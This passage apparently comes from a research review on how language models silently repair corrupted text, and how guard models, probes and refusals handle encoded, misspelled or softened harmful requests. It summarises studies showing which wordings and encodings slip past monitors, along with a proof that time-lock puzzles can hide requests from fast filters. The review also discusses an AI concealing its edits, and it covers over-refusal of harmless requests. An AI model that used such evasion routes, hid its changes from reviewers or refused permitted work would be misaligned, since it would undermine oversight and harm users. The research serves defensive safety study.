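Three of the seven models, GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, relied on plausibility more when they had to solve the sums than when they could ignore them. The effect was small in o3-mini and o4-mini, whose accuracy stayed near 100%. GPT-4.1 and three open models had trouble whenever the sentence contained sums, whether or not they had to solve them. For those four, having the sums in the text may have mattered more than having to solve them.

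Emura and Sugawara also tested people with the easiest sums. The gap between plausible and implausible sentences was 6.4 percentage points when people solved the sums, 3.5 when they ignored them and 2.5 when there were no sums. Only 14 of the 33 participants met the inclusion criteria, so this is weak evidence that people and models respond alike.

The three affected models made most of their errors on sentences such as "The chef sent the friend to the gift". The main words, "chef", "sent", "friend" and "gift", suggest a sensible event on their own. The models may have ignored "to" rather than inferred that the writer had made a mistake, and a yes-or-no answer would look the same in either case.

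### Keeping errors and making them

Models with a strong habit of cleaning up text should have trouble leaving an error alone or making one on request. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,012 questions in English and Chinese that conflict with what models usually learn in training. Three of its eight categories are relevant to silent repair.

In one category, the model must produce deliberate flaws, such as three sentences with one, two and three typos respectively. In another, it must answer from a passage that contradicts known facts. In one example, the passage attributes *The Hound of the Baskervilles* to H.G. Wells, and the instructions forbid the model to correct any information. The third category contains faulty questions. In one, the model must choose how many televisions two workshops make in 20 days if one makes 36 a day and the other makes 40.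 The answer is 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519, and a good response would point out that the correct answer is missing.

These are the English scores, out of 100, for some of the models:

| Model | Makes errors on request | Keeps to a false passage | Points out a faulty question |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, high reasoning | 88.4 | 82.1 | 56.7 |
| Claude 4 Opus, reasoning | 83.7 | 85.2 | 29.6 |
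| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 56.6 | 68.5 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | 35.7 | 51.9 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 47.3 | 72.2 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3-30B, no reasoning | 14.0 | 45.7 | 27.0 |

The strongest models of 2025 could usually make and keep errors when told to. Some of their failures had nothing to do with a habit of correction. Claude, for example, lost a point on the three-sentence task because it put its typos in the wrong places and made too many in the last sentence.

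Pointing out errors without being asked was much harder. In both English and Chinese, the reasoning versions of both Qwen models were better at following odd instructions but worse at flagging faulty questions. More reasoning therefore doesn't necessarily make a model more likely to flag errors. Each English category had only about 50 questions, but the gap for the larger Qwen model is too wide to attribute to a few unlucky answers.

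A low score doesn't always mean that the model stayed silent about an error, either. In one problem, a cup weighs 150 grams when full of water and 100 grams after someone pours out two-thirds of the water. Claude worked out that the empty cup weighs 75 grams, wrote that 75 was not among the options and that the problem might be at fault, and then chose 45 as "a reasonable middle value". It failed the question, but anyone reading its answer would know what was wrong with the problem.

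### Hard examples

If someone types "Waht is the capital of France?" and the model answers "Paris", it has repaired the typo silently. This is harmless because the question has only one plausible reading. A chatbot that commented on every typo would be tiresome. Silent repair is a problem only when someone might need to know what the original text was or how the model interpreted it.

Proofreading is harder to classify. A user who asks for a corrected letter knows that the model may have changed it, so the spelling fixes are disclosed in a general way even without a list. An unlisted change to a date or to the meaning of a sentence is still silent, because the user has no reason to expect it. Models can also miss errors when proofreading. Liang and Zhang (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Not (Yet) Spelling Correctors*, found that vision-language models, including GPT-4o and Claude, did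 far worse than people at correcting real misspellings in images. A model that tends to correct text when copying it may therefore still proofread badly.

The surname Freind looks like a misspelling of "friend". A model that changes it introduces an error into correct text, but the log would look the same as one from a successful silent repair. To tell the two apart, a person would need to know that the name was right, perhaps from another document. The replaced names in the Uruguayan archive create the same difficulty, because a reader who has only the transcription can't tell that they were replaced.

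Silent repair matters most when a damaged word has two plausible corrections. "Avejas" is one letter away from both "abejas" (bees) and "ovejas" (sheep). Spanish speakers pronounce "b" and "v" alike, which makes "abejas" more likely, but in a report about livestock "ovejas" might be more likely. If a model writes either word without comment, its output doesn't show that the other was plausible.

The choice can also depend on what the model has memorized. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* describes a puzzle about measuring water with jugs, in which the researchers replaced a 6 with a lookalike character. Models got it wrong, and the researchers attribute this to the textbook and online versions, which use an 8-gallon jug. A person would recognize the 6 by its shape, but a model may fill in the 8 from memory. If the model writes out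 the puzzle before solving it, a reader can spot the 8. If it gives only the answer, the reader may think it made an arithmetic mistake. A model would avoid the problem by asking the user which number they meant, as the Jais developers trained their model to do with ambiguous text.

### How often models leave a trace

Models often show how they have read damaged text. Qwen3-30B, for example, tried to write out a clean copy of most of Zhuo and colleagues' damaged mathematics problems. This is strong evidence against the idea that repair usually happens out of sight. It is weaker evidence about whether models mention the damage. The researchers counted clean copies, not comments on the damage, so we don't know how often Qwen mentioned the scrambling.

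The task's format also affects what a model can report. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* instructed the general-purpose models to output only the text of the document, so a note about a misspelling would have broken the instruction. The models could still have copied the misspelling, so failing to copy it was an error. But the lack of a comment is weak evidence of what they would do if they were allowed to add one. The same is true of the yes-or-no questions about candles and cocktails.

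Repairs probably leave the fewest traces when the answer is short, the damage is slight and the model writes no reasoning. Most everyday typos occur under these conditions. A model is more likely to write the text out when a long problem is heavily damaged, so the repairs that look most impressive may also be the easiest to find in a log.

### Omission and concealment

Not mentioning a repair is an omission. It is concealment only if the model has information about the change and withholds or denies it to keep someone from finding out. Omission and concealment can produce identical logs, so a missing comment is not evidence of concealment.

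An experiment could test for concealment by asking a model afterwards whether it had changed anything, and using a probe to check whether its activations distinguished the damaged word from a clean one. It could also vary who would see the answer and what penalty the model would face for reporting the change. If the model reported harmless repairs but left out those it would be penalized for, mere omission would no longer be a good explanation. None of the studies of transcription or odd sentences tested this.

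*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* concludes that the model it studied, Qwen3-VL-4B, notices the damage and rewrites the word anyway. The model gave up to about twice as much attention to a shuffled word as to the same word undamaged. But that is an average over all the shuffled words, most of which the model copied correctly. It restored only 20, and 19 of these were in the quarter of words whose internal representations had changed least, which was also the quarter that received the least attention. When the model restored a word, it may have had little internal sign that anything was wrong, in which case it was not concealing anything.

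The effect of instructions also suggests that the models leave repairs unmentioned without trying to hide them. When told to stop correcting the student's mathematics, GPT-4.1-mini stopped and the two Qwen models corrected it less. Qwen 3.6 did not follow a similar instruction in the Uruguayan archive, but it kept one misspelling and corrected another, with no apparent advantage in either choice. An inconsistent habit explains this better than an attempt to hide something.

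The reason a model doesn't report a change makes no difference to someone who relies on the false copy, but it affects what an operator can do about it. If the model merely tends not to mention changes, asking it to mark every one may work. If it were concealing them, it could leave out the important ones and appear to comply, so the operator would have to compare its output with the original text.

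## Reading a harmful request and acting on it

A guard model that lets a disguised harmful request through may have failed to recover the harmful content, or may have recovered it and still answered "safe". An operator who counts only the harmful requests that get through can't tell which happened.

In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang and colleagues separate these failures because their remedies differ. The obvious remedy for an unenforced request, which the guard has read but not blocked, is more training on verdicts. An unread request requires a guard that reads better or another program that decodes the text first. The division is less clear in practice, since training on corrupted examples might teach a guard to read them as well as to judge them. Still, a developer who misidentifies the failure could spend a lot of effort for little improvement.

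### Two guards and 19 encodings

Zhang and colleagues studied two open guard models, Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) and WildGuard (7 billion). They took 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark and 100 harmless ones on matching topics. Without the matching, a probe could separate the two groups by topic rather than by harm.

They encoded all 200 requests in 19 ways. Twelve were ciphers and computer codes, and two changed the order of the characters or words. The other five were surface encodings, most of which leave the text legible to a person but change the characters a program receives. A short line before each encoded request named the encoding.

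The researchers took two measurements from each pass through the guard. They measured its verdict by comparing the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" at the point where it writes its label. To measure whether its activations distinguished harmful from harmless requests, they trained a probe on the activations for plain text and applied it unchanged to the encoded versions. They didn't train the probe on encoded text because it could have learned any difference between the harmful and harmless strings, even if the guard had decoded neither.

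| | Guard answers "unsafe" | Guard answers "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Probe finds harmful content | Read and blocked | Unenforced |
| Probe finds none | Blocked without reading | Unread |

A probe can also fail for reasons unrelated to the guard, so Zhang and colleagues filled in this table only for encodings where they had good reason to trust the probe. They called the others unmeasured rather than concluding that the guard had not read them.

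### Why most of the encodings dropped out

The probe's score was the chance that it would rank a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The researchers tried the probe at two positions in each of the guard's 32 layers and kept the best of the 64 scores. Because the best of 64 scores can be high by luck, they also shuffled the "harmful" and "harmless" labels 200 times and recorded the best score each time. The real score was higher than nearly all the shuffled ones for 17 encodings on Llama Guard 3 and 12 on WildGuard.

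Length explained many of these results. The harmful requests averaged 86 characters and the harmless ones 74, and the encodings preserved that difference, so a probe could do well by responding to length alone. When the researchers shuffled labels only among requests of similar length, which gave the shuffled scores the same advantage, only six and seven encodings passed.

The next control used encodings that the guards presumably could not decode. A guard model only gives verdicts, so the researchers tested the general-purpose models from which developers had built the two guards. One failed completely on 12 of the encodings and the other on 14. Any success the probe had on those encodings must have come from something other than decoded content, so the researchers kept other encodings only if the probe did clearly better on them. That left four encodings for each guard. In the most striking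 result of the first analysis, one guard had seemed to represent 77 of the 100 harmful requests in a cipher but blocked none. The control removed this result because the guard's parent model could not decode any of the requests.

The last control tested whether the probe had memorised the requests. The researchers had trained it on plain versions of the same 200 requests, so it might have been matching each encoded request to its plain version and returning the learned label. They retrained it on half the requests and tested it on encoded versions of the other half, repeating this with 200 random splits. The highest score fell from 0.985 to 0.845.

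| Control | Explanation it tests | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all labels | Luck | 17 | 12 |
| Shuffle among similar lengths | Harmful requests are longer | 6 | 7 |
| Compare with undecodable encodings | The probe responds to surface patterns | 4 | 4 |
| Test on requests new to the probe | The probe remembers the request | 3 | 4 |

The numbers are encodings, out of 19, on which the researchers could still trust the probe.

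A guard might react to the line announcing an encoding, so the researchers also ran a control for the verdicts, putting that line in front of plain requests. For one encoding, a guard blocked 44 of 100 harmless plain requests with the line but only 25 of 100 encoded harmful ones. The researchers dropped that encoding, which left three for each guard. One of the three only reorders whole words and serves as a comparison.

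### How many requests were read but not blocked?

On one surface encoding, the probe found harmful content in about 8 of 100 harmful requests that one guard had passed as safe (2 to 16 across the random splits), and in about 7 of 100 for the other guard (2 to 14). Before the memory control, the numbers were 17 and 23. On the remaining encodings, the range included zero.

Zhang and colleagues regard the counts of 8 and 7 as lower bounds because the retrained probe tends to miss content. But their threshold also produces false positives. They counted a request as read if it scored higher than three-quarters of the harmless requests in the same encoding, so a quarter of the harmless requests passed too. One guard missed 17 harmful requests in this encoding and the other missed 29. If the probe scored these requests no higher than harmless ones, about 4 and 7 would pass by chance. The first guard's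 count of 8 is about twice that, but the second guard's count of 7 is no higher than chance. The evidence that the guards read harmful requests without acting on them is therefore modest for both, though stronger for the first.

The probe found almost no requests that a guard had blocked without reading, which suggests that neither guard simply reacts to strange formatting. This result is less reliable than it looks, because the probe had seen the requests before and the threshold was more generous than usual. At the usual threshold, the memory control raised the number from at most 4 per 100 to between 7 and 26.

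Whether the guards could read the true ciphers has not been measured. Neither guard blocked more than 2 of 100 harmful requests in any of these ciphers, but the researchers don't conclude that the guards couldn't read them, because the content could be present in a form or at a position that a simple probe misses.

The study is also correlational, so it does not show whether the verdict depended on the information the probe found. To find out, the researchers would have to alter that information and see whether the verdict changed, which they name as their next experiment. Both guards date from 2024, and all the requests were in English, so the counts may not apply to the guards companies use now or to requests in other languages.

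### Separate signals for harm and refusal

The protected model can fail in the same two ways and can also refuse for the wrong reason. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, sorts responses by whether they show any recognition of the harm and whether they withhold help.

| | Withholds the help | Gives the help |
|---|---|---|
| Shows recognition of the harm | Genuine refusal | Informed compliance |
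| Shows none | Blind refusal | Deflection |

"Deflection" here includes answering only the innocent reading of an ambiguous request. Blind refusals can make a model look safe when it has stopped understanding requests. But the scheme relies on what the model writes, so a short, generic refusal would count as blind even if the model had recognised the harm.

A model's activations offer more direct evidence. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the fixed tokens between the request and the model's answer. They chose these positions because models refused far fewer harmful requests when the fixed tokens were missing, so part of the decision to refuse seemed to form there.

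Zhao and colleagues then looked at the model's mistakes, where it accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the end of the request, the model's internal representations of harmful requests it accepted resembled those of harmful requests it refused. A few tokens later, they resembled those of harmless requests it accepted. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern. The model therefore seemed to distinguish harmful from harmless requests at the earlier position, and refusal from acceptance at the later one.

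Alternatively, the later position might also encode harmfulness, and the model might misjudge some requests. To test this, Zhao and colleagues calculated two directions in the activations, one pointing from harmless requests to harmful ones and the other from accepted requests to refused ones. They report that in Llama 2 the two directions had a similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 would mean they were the same. Adding either direction to the activations for a harmless request made the model more likely to refuse it.

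The two directions had different effects when the researchers changed the question. They told the model that a user wanted to make a cake and asked whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction left it at "No". The harmfulness direction altered the model's assessment of the request, while the refusal direction mostly produced words of refusal. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone provides because the researchers intervened on the model.

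Later work supports the separation but suggests that it varies between models. *HARC* (2026) reports distinct signals for harmfulness and refusal in five model families, with the greatest divergence in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that removing the refusal direction from OLMo-3, an open model, cut refusals from 25% to zero but barely changed the model's moral-judgment score. Another test swapped progressively larger parts of the model's moral information between the requests in each of 42 matched pairs. As the parts grew, moral judgments followed the swapped information more closely, but swapping more than a single harm signal had no further effect on refusals. Llama's refusals seemed to draw on broader moral information.

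If refusal depends on one narrow signal, a model might recover the subject of a corrupted request well enough to answer it without activating that signal. This is a hypothesis, since the requests in these experiments were not misspelled.

Some harmful requests produce a clear internal signal and still get an answer. *SafeDepth* (2026) examines a method that lets a model skip some of its layers to save computation. A probe could distinguish harmful from harmless requests well by the 16th layer. Yet 62 of 200 harmful requests (31%) led to a harmful answer even though their activations were on the dangerous side of the dividing line at the 20th layer. In one example, whether the model refused depended on a single later decision about whether to run a layer. This is close to the unenforced failure in a guard, but skipping layers could itself have weakened the refusals, so the 31% figure is not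 an estimate for ordinary models.

### Typos and safety behaviour

Typos can change a model's safety behaviour even when nobody intends them to. *Can Typos Cause Harm?* (Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Arizona State University, 2026) tested several open models on harmful questions with realistic changes, including typos and paraphrases. Some responses that had been safe became unsafe, while some questions that had received unsafe answers were now refused.

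Zinjad and colleagues combine typos with paraphrases, so their overall finding can't be attributed to misspellings alone. Models' answers also vary between runs, so some would flip even if the researchers asked the identical question twice, and a flip rate means little without that comparison.

David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) measured this more precisely in *Latent Undertow*, a study of probes as safety checks. They made small typing errors in harmless and malicious requests, such as a neighbouring-key typo in the last word or a full stop in place of a question mark. They had a language model compare each altered request with the original, and it judged the intent unchanged in 94.6% of pairs. They then tested a probe trained to detect malicious requests from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, with the threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests.

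The probe caught 97.4% of malicious requests on clean text and 85.4% when an average of 3.3 characters per message were altered. The proportion it missed rose more than fivefold, from 2.6% to 14.6%, although a person would barely notice the altered characters.

The cause was mostly the probe's position. A typo sharply changes the activations at the affected token, but about ten tokens later less than 15% of the change remains. This probe used only the last token of the user's message, and several of the typos were close to it. When David and colleagues added a short fixed text after the message and applied a probe there instead, the loss shrank from 12 percentage points to 0.6, so the information needed to detect a malicious request was still available.

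Errors spread throughout a message are harder to deal with. When the researchers put a typo in every second word, probes that combined information from many tokens also lost accuracy. The model's responses changed more often too, and in one example a malicious request got past its safety training. In ordinary use, though, unfamiliar data may be a bigger problem than typos. When the researchers tested their probes on typo-free text of kinds missing from the training set, accuracy fell from over 99% to between 77% and 81%.

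### Refusing the format

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that safety training covers fewer forms of text than a model's general ability does, so a model may understand a request in a form it has not learned to refuse. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used the same 100 harmful and 100 matched harmless requests as the study of guard models, which Haoyu Zhang also led.

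Most tests of encoded requests include only the harmful ones, so a model that refuses anything in that format gets an excellent score. The researchers therefore calculated what they call the harm gap:

harm gap = share of harmful requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

These are the percentages that each model refused in plain text and in one surface encoding:

| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, encoded | Harmless, encoded |
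|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92 | 10 | 99 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92 | 11 | 91 | 30 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95 | 16 | 93 | 48 |
| Mistral-7B | 38 | 1 | 91 | 63 |

When requests were encoded, Llama's harm gap fell from 82 points to zero, while Qwen's fell only from 81 to 61. This difference is hidden if the models are judged only by the encoded harmful requests, on which all four look almost equally safe. Inability to read the text doesn't explain Llama's refusals, since all four models could decode between 88% and 98% of requests in this encoding when asked to. Even so, their refusals depended heavily on the format.

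Much of the effect on Llama came from the template around each encoded request, not from the altered characters. The template announced an encoding and asked the model to work with it. Llama refused 83% of harmless plain-text requests placed in that template, while Qwen refused 12%, about as many as without it. Ordinary typos come with no such announcement, so these results probably overstate how often a model would refuse a harmless request because of poor spelling.

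The models refused too often on this encoding, contrary to the 2023 idea, which predicts too few refusals. Results on a second surface encoding fit the prediction better. Two of the models could decode it perfectly when asked, but they refused only about half of the harmful requests written in it, compared with more than 90% in plain text. The effect on refusal therefore depends on the encoding.

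The Tülu developers published versions of their model from three successive stages of training, which allowed the researchers to test whether safety training carries over to encoded text. Between the earliest and latest versions, the harm gap rose from 55 to 80 points in plain text and from 20 to 46 points in the encoding in the table. Training improved both by almost the same amount, so the difference between plain and encoded text stayed at about 35 points. In this family of small models, then, the 2023 idea still holds in a weaker form: safety training improves behaviour on unusual text, but not enough to match behaviour on plain text.

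The behavior of the largest commercial models is less clear. Claude Opus 4.6 refused harmless mathematics problems in strange layouts, and Golikov and colleagues attribute these refusals to safety filters. The refusals suggest that format can still trigger false alarms in a much stronger system, but they don't show how well such a system distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in the same format.

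### Whether guards and refusals fail together

A guard in front of a model is most useful if it catches the requests that the model would answer. Suppose a guard misses 20% of harmful requests and the model answers 20% of them. If these failures are independent, both checks fail on 4% of harmful requests. If they occur on the same requests, both checks fail on 20%, and the guard prevents no harmful answers.

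Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured this overlap by varying the wording of requests, but not their spelling. Karne prepared an indirect, a direct and a blunt version of each of 647 harmful requests, all with the same aim. Language models checked that the aim had not changed, and two people checked a sample. Karne then sampled eight responses to each version from the protected model, Google's open model Gemma-4-31B, and counted a version as answered if the model complied at least once.

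Gemma answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. It refused 344 requests in blunt form but answered them in a softer one. For 297 of these, two automated graders both found at least one harmful answer, so for most of these requests Gemma was not just giving harmless replies to milder questions.

Karne tested seven monitors: four guard models, two probes on Gemma's activations and a version of Latent Guard, a detector that Zhao and colleagues built from the harmfulness signal. Each had a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary conversations. All seven caught a smaller share of the requests that Gemma answered than of those it refused. One guard, for example, flagged 40% of all the indirect requests but only about 88 of the 340 that Gemma answered. It would have flagged about 136 of those if its failures had been unrelated to Gemma's.

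Of the 344 requests that became answerable when softened, the guard models passed between 153 and 321, and the three monitors that used Gemma's activations passed between 259 and 270. Combining monitors helped little. The best pair passed 108, compared with 153 for the best single guard, but it flagged 1.8% of ordinary conversations. At that same rate, the best single guard passed 116.

These results qualify Zhao and colleagues' claim that a model's internal signal for harmfulness is more robust than its refusals. On requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, their Latent Guard was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. But in Karne's experiment, the harmfulness signal itself weakened as the wording became softer, and Latent Guard caught only 24% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. A monitor that reads the protected model's activations can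 use any meaning the model has recovered from corrupted text, but it also inherits the model's errors about what is harmful.

Karne's explanation is that models and guards both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. To test this, Karne calculated the average difference in one guard's activations between indirect and blunt requests, then added it to the guard's activations as it processed indirect requests that Gemma had answered. This raised the share flagged from 26% to 100%, even though the text was the same. A difference calculated from harmless requests raised it to 96%, while a random change of the same size had no effect, so the guard was responding at least partly to bluntness itself.

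When Karne trained this guard on all three wordings of harmful requests, it caught 98% of new harmful requests in indirect wording that Gemma would answer, up from 24%. But it also flagged 16% of harmless requests in indirect wording, because its training data had included that style only with the label "unsafe". Adding harmless requests in all three wordings cut those false alarms to 1.1%, while the guard still caught 89% of the harmful ones. The same mistake would be easy to make with typos, since a guard trained on misspelled harmful requests and correctly spelled harmless ones might learn to treat misspelling as a sign of harm.

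Corrupted text could produce the same overlap if the damage fell on the blunt words that both checks rely on. It could also produce much less overlap, because a small guard may fail to read a word that a larger model repairs easily, and the larger model can then refuse. Karne's experiment cannot show which is more common, because every program in it could read every word.

Haoyu Zhang's two studies come closer, because they use the same requests and the same surface encoding. The two guards missed 8 and 25 of the 100 harmful requests in that encoding, and the four protected models each failed to refuse between 1 and 9. For the guard that missed 25 and a model that failed to refuse 9, about 2 requests would get past both if their failures were unrelated, all 9 if the guard missed every request the model failed to refuse, and none if they never failed on the same request. The published totals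 are consistent with all three possibilities. The two experiments also introduced the encoded text slightly differently, so an exact count would require running the guard and the model on identical prompts and comparing their results for each request.

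## Why a filter and a model can disagree about what a text says

A guard and the model behind it may fail on different requests because they read the same text differently. Two systems disagree in reading when they receive the same characters and recover different messages. They disagree in judgement when they recover the same message but only one of them labels it harmful. In simplified form:

verdict = judgement(reading(characters, context))

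The formula leaves out classifiers that react to one alarming word without recovering any message.

Guards can differ widely in judgement even when the text is easy to read. Zhang and colleagues also gave their two guards the harmless requests in plain text, and one guard blocked 22 percentage points more of them than the other. Both could presumably read ordinary English, so most of that gap must come from judgement. An operator who saw the same gap on misspelled requests without testing clean ones might easily blame the spelling.

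### One sentence, several readings

"She's taking a gnu to school tomorrow" contains no error. A gnu is an African antelope, but the word has the same letters as "gun". Suppose a parent has told a chatbot that a daughter's class is studying African animals. The parent then sends this sentence and asks what she could say about it. The readers in this table are invented:

| Reader | What it receives | What it recovers | Verdict |
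|---|---|---|---|
| Person | The whole conversation | A toy gnu for a lesson | Harmless |
| Large model | The whole conversation | A toy gnu for a lesson | Harmless, so it answers |
| Small filter | The last message | A gnu | Harmless |
| Small filter with a spell-checker | The last message | A gun | Harmful, so it blocks the message |
| More lenient filter with a spell-checker | The last message | A gun | Harmless, because there is no threat |

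The last two filters agree on what the message says but differ in their judgement of it. The filter that blocks the message reads it differently from the large model, and wrongly, because it has repaired innocent text into something alarming. As a result, the chatbot refuses to discuss antelopes and the parent isn't told why.

The filter's mistake may be reasonable, given how little text it received. Suppose that, without the earlier message, a sentence about a gun is 400 times as likely as one about a gnu, and that people swap two letters in such a word once in 200 times. By the rule for noisy-channel inference, there is then about a 67% chance that a writer who typed "gnu" meant "gun". If the earlier message makes the gnu 100 times as likely as the gun, that chance falls below 0.01%. Two readers could therefore apply the same rule correctly and still disagree because only one had the earlier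 message.

### What makes readings differ

A filter and a model with different tokenizers can split the same text into different tokens. Zhang and colleagues note that some encodings increase the number of tokens a filter receives without changing the number of characters. This probably matters most for small filters, since the smallest model in Zhuo and colleagues' tests coped much worse with broken tokens than larger ones did. But those tests compared models on mathematics problems, so the idea that token splits make a filter and the model behind it disagree is an inference.

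Larger models also generally recover more damaged text, but companies have good reasons to use small filters. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama Guard took 0.028 seconds per conversation, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3, used as a filter, took 7.22 seconds and cost about one cent. A seven-second wait before every reply would annoy most users. A filter's training also affects how well it reads damaged text. Developers train it to give the right label, and if its training examples contain few misspellings, it gets little practice reading them.

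A model may see more context than the guard even when both receive the user's message unchanged. Some chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds documents and adds them to the request. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, where the model receives the documents but the guard checks only the user's question, or the question and the answer. The documents may also exceed the guard's input limit. Most requests with eight or more documents were too long for Llama Guard 2. An operator would have to shorten the text for the guard, which might remove the passage that explains an odd word.

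Preprocessing can cause a disagreement by giving the filter and the model different text. If a spell-checker changes "gnu" to "gun" only in the filter's copy, the filter can classify that copy correctly and still be wrong about the user's message. An application can also change only the model's copy, for example by removing invisible characters that remain in the filter's. The operator therefore has to apply the same normalization to both copies or keep track of how they differ.

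### Verdicts that change on clean text

A guard's verdict can also change when nobody has damaged the text. She and colleagues measured this by adding ordinary documents to requests and calculating a flip rate:

flip rate = verdicts that changed ÷ all verdicts compared

The researchers took 6,795 harmful requests from public tests and added the five most relevant passages from English Wikipedia to each. Three versions of Llama Guard, and two of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models instructed to act as guards, judged the requests with and without the passages. In the test on answers, the guards judged the same answers with and without the passages.

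| | Checking requests | Checking answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average flip rate | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Range across the five guards | 3% to 24% | 5% to 15% |
| Flips from a right verdict to a wrong one | 72% | 64% of 150 checked by hand |

Most flips made the guards worse. When they checked requests, their average false negative rate rose by 7.3 percentage points. A single passage caused most of the change. The smaller gpt-oss model, for example, changed 12.4% of its verdicts on answers when given one passage and 15.5% when given eight.

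Irrelevant passages, drawn at random from Wikipedia, also changed verdicts. They usually changed fewer than relevant passages did, but they changed more when Llama Guard 4 checked requests. Llama Guard 4 changed more verdicts on requests than any other guard, but on answers it was the most stable of the three Llama Guards. Giving the gpt-oss models more time to reason, or telling guards how to treat the documents, reduced these changes only slightly.

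These flips don't show that the guards misread anything. A passage about chemistry might make a request look more like schoolwork to a guard that still reads it correctly. The study does give research on corrupted text a baseline. If a few harmless paragraphs can change a tenth of a guard's verdicts, a similar change after adding typos is not strong evidence that the guard has particular trouble reading them. Operators also have to choose between a guard that lacks the documents the model has and one that sees them but may become less reliable.

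### A proof about fast filters

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that, if certain assumptions about cryptography hold, better training cannot remove all disagreement between a small filter and some large models.

Their first premise is that the filter does much less computing than the model. *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), the notes of a class that Gluch taught at MIT, describes a model that runs for t steps per token and a filter that runs for fewer than t^ε, where ε is between 0 and 1. If ε were 0.5 and the model took a million steps, the filter would take fewer than a thousand. The theorem guarantees only that some suitable ε exists, so a company cannot use it to work out how small a filter is too small. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) defend the premise in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for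 AI Alignment*, the conference version of the paper, by pointing to Llama Guard 4. It has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than they expect GPT-5 or Gemini to have.

The filter also has no access to the model's weights or activations once it is in use, though its developers can train it on any data and send test questions to the model. Ordinary users send a wide variety of requests, and the filter must let nearly all of them through, because otherwise a filter that blocked everything would count as a perfect defence.

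The last premise is that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a problem that someone can create quickly but that others can solve only through a long series of steps. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed the best-known kind in 1996. Its solution is

solution = r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two secret prime numbers, r is a random number below n, and "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. The solver has to square r again and again, t times in all.

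In a toy version, the primes are 7 and 11, so n is 77, with r = 2 and t = 10. A solver who doesn't know the primes starts with 2 and squares ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time, and gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The creator can take a shortcut by multiplying 7 − 1 by 11 − 1 to get 60. Dividing 2^10, or 1,024, by 60 leaves a remainder of 4, so the solution is 2^4, which is 16. Anyone can factor 77, but real puzzles use enormous primes. Extra processors hardly help because each squaring needs the result of the one before. Cryptographers believe there is no general shortcut without the primes, but nobody has proved it.

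Ball and colleagues use such a puzzle to hide a harmful request. A program that writes prompts uses random numbers to choose among possible words. They replace those numbers with the puzzle, which looks just as random, so the prompt reads like any other. A specially built model recovers the puzzle from the wording, solves it and acts on the hidden request. A much faster filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle.

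"No efficient filter" means that no filter within the time limit can distinguish these prompts from ordinary ones much better than chance, whatever its design or training. The measure is the filter's advantage:

advantage = |P(flag | hidden request) − P(flag | ordinary request)|

The theorem limits this advantage, and the limit approaches zero as the numbers in the puzzle get longer. When they are long enough, a filter that flags 1% of ordinary requests would also flag about 1% of requests with hidden content. Experiments could not establish this because they can test only existing filters.

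The result is much narrower for models than for filters. As Marinov and Fitzgerald explain, the theorem states that every honest model has a malicious counterpart that defeats fast filters, not that any particular model already in use behaves like that counterpart. Ball and colleagues themselves call the behaviour of their constructed models "contrived".

They reply that cryptographic weaknesses have often looked contrived until someone exploited them. Their example is the 2016 attack on programs running on the Ethereum blockchain, in which thieves used a seemingly artificial flaw to take more than $60 million. This precedent is a good reason to take the theorem seriously, but it doesn't show that ordinary training would produce a model with a hidden puzzle-solver.

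Misspelled requests are different because reading "lotbs" as "bolts" takes very little computing, and nothing in the proof prevents a small filter from doing it. The theorem rules out a fast external filter that is guaranteed to protect every possible model, but it doesn't estimate how often today's filters misread typos.

The 2025 paper also covers slower filters. Even a filter with more computing power than the model can fail if the malicious model shares a secret key with the user, or publishes a key that the user can apply. These results need different cryptographic assumptions and a model that cooperates with the user, so they apply less directly to a company trying to make its own model safe.

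### Three ways around the proof

A filter on the answer has more information than a filter on the request. Ball and colleagues proved in a second theorem that a filter on the answer can fail even if it runs for longer than the model, but the theorem applies only when the harm is hard to recognise. Their example is a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of client. They accept that a filter is easy to build when the harm in an answer is easy to recognise. So the theorem does not rule out catching plainly written dangerous instructions, even if the filter on the request could not read the request that produced them.

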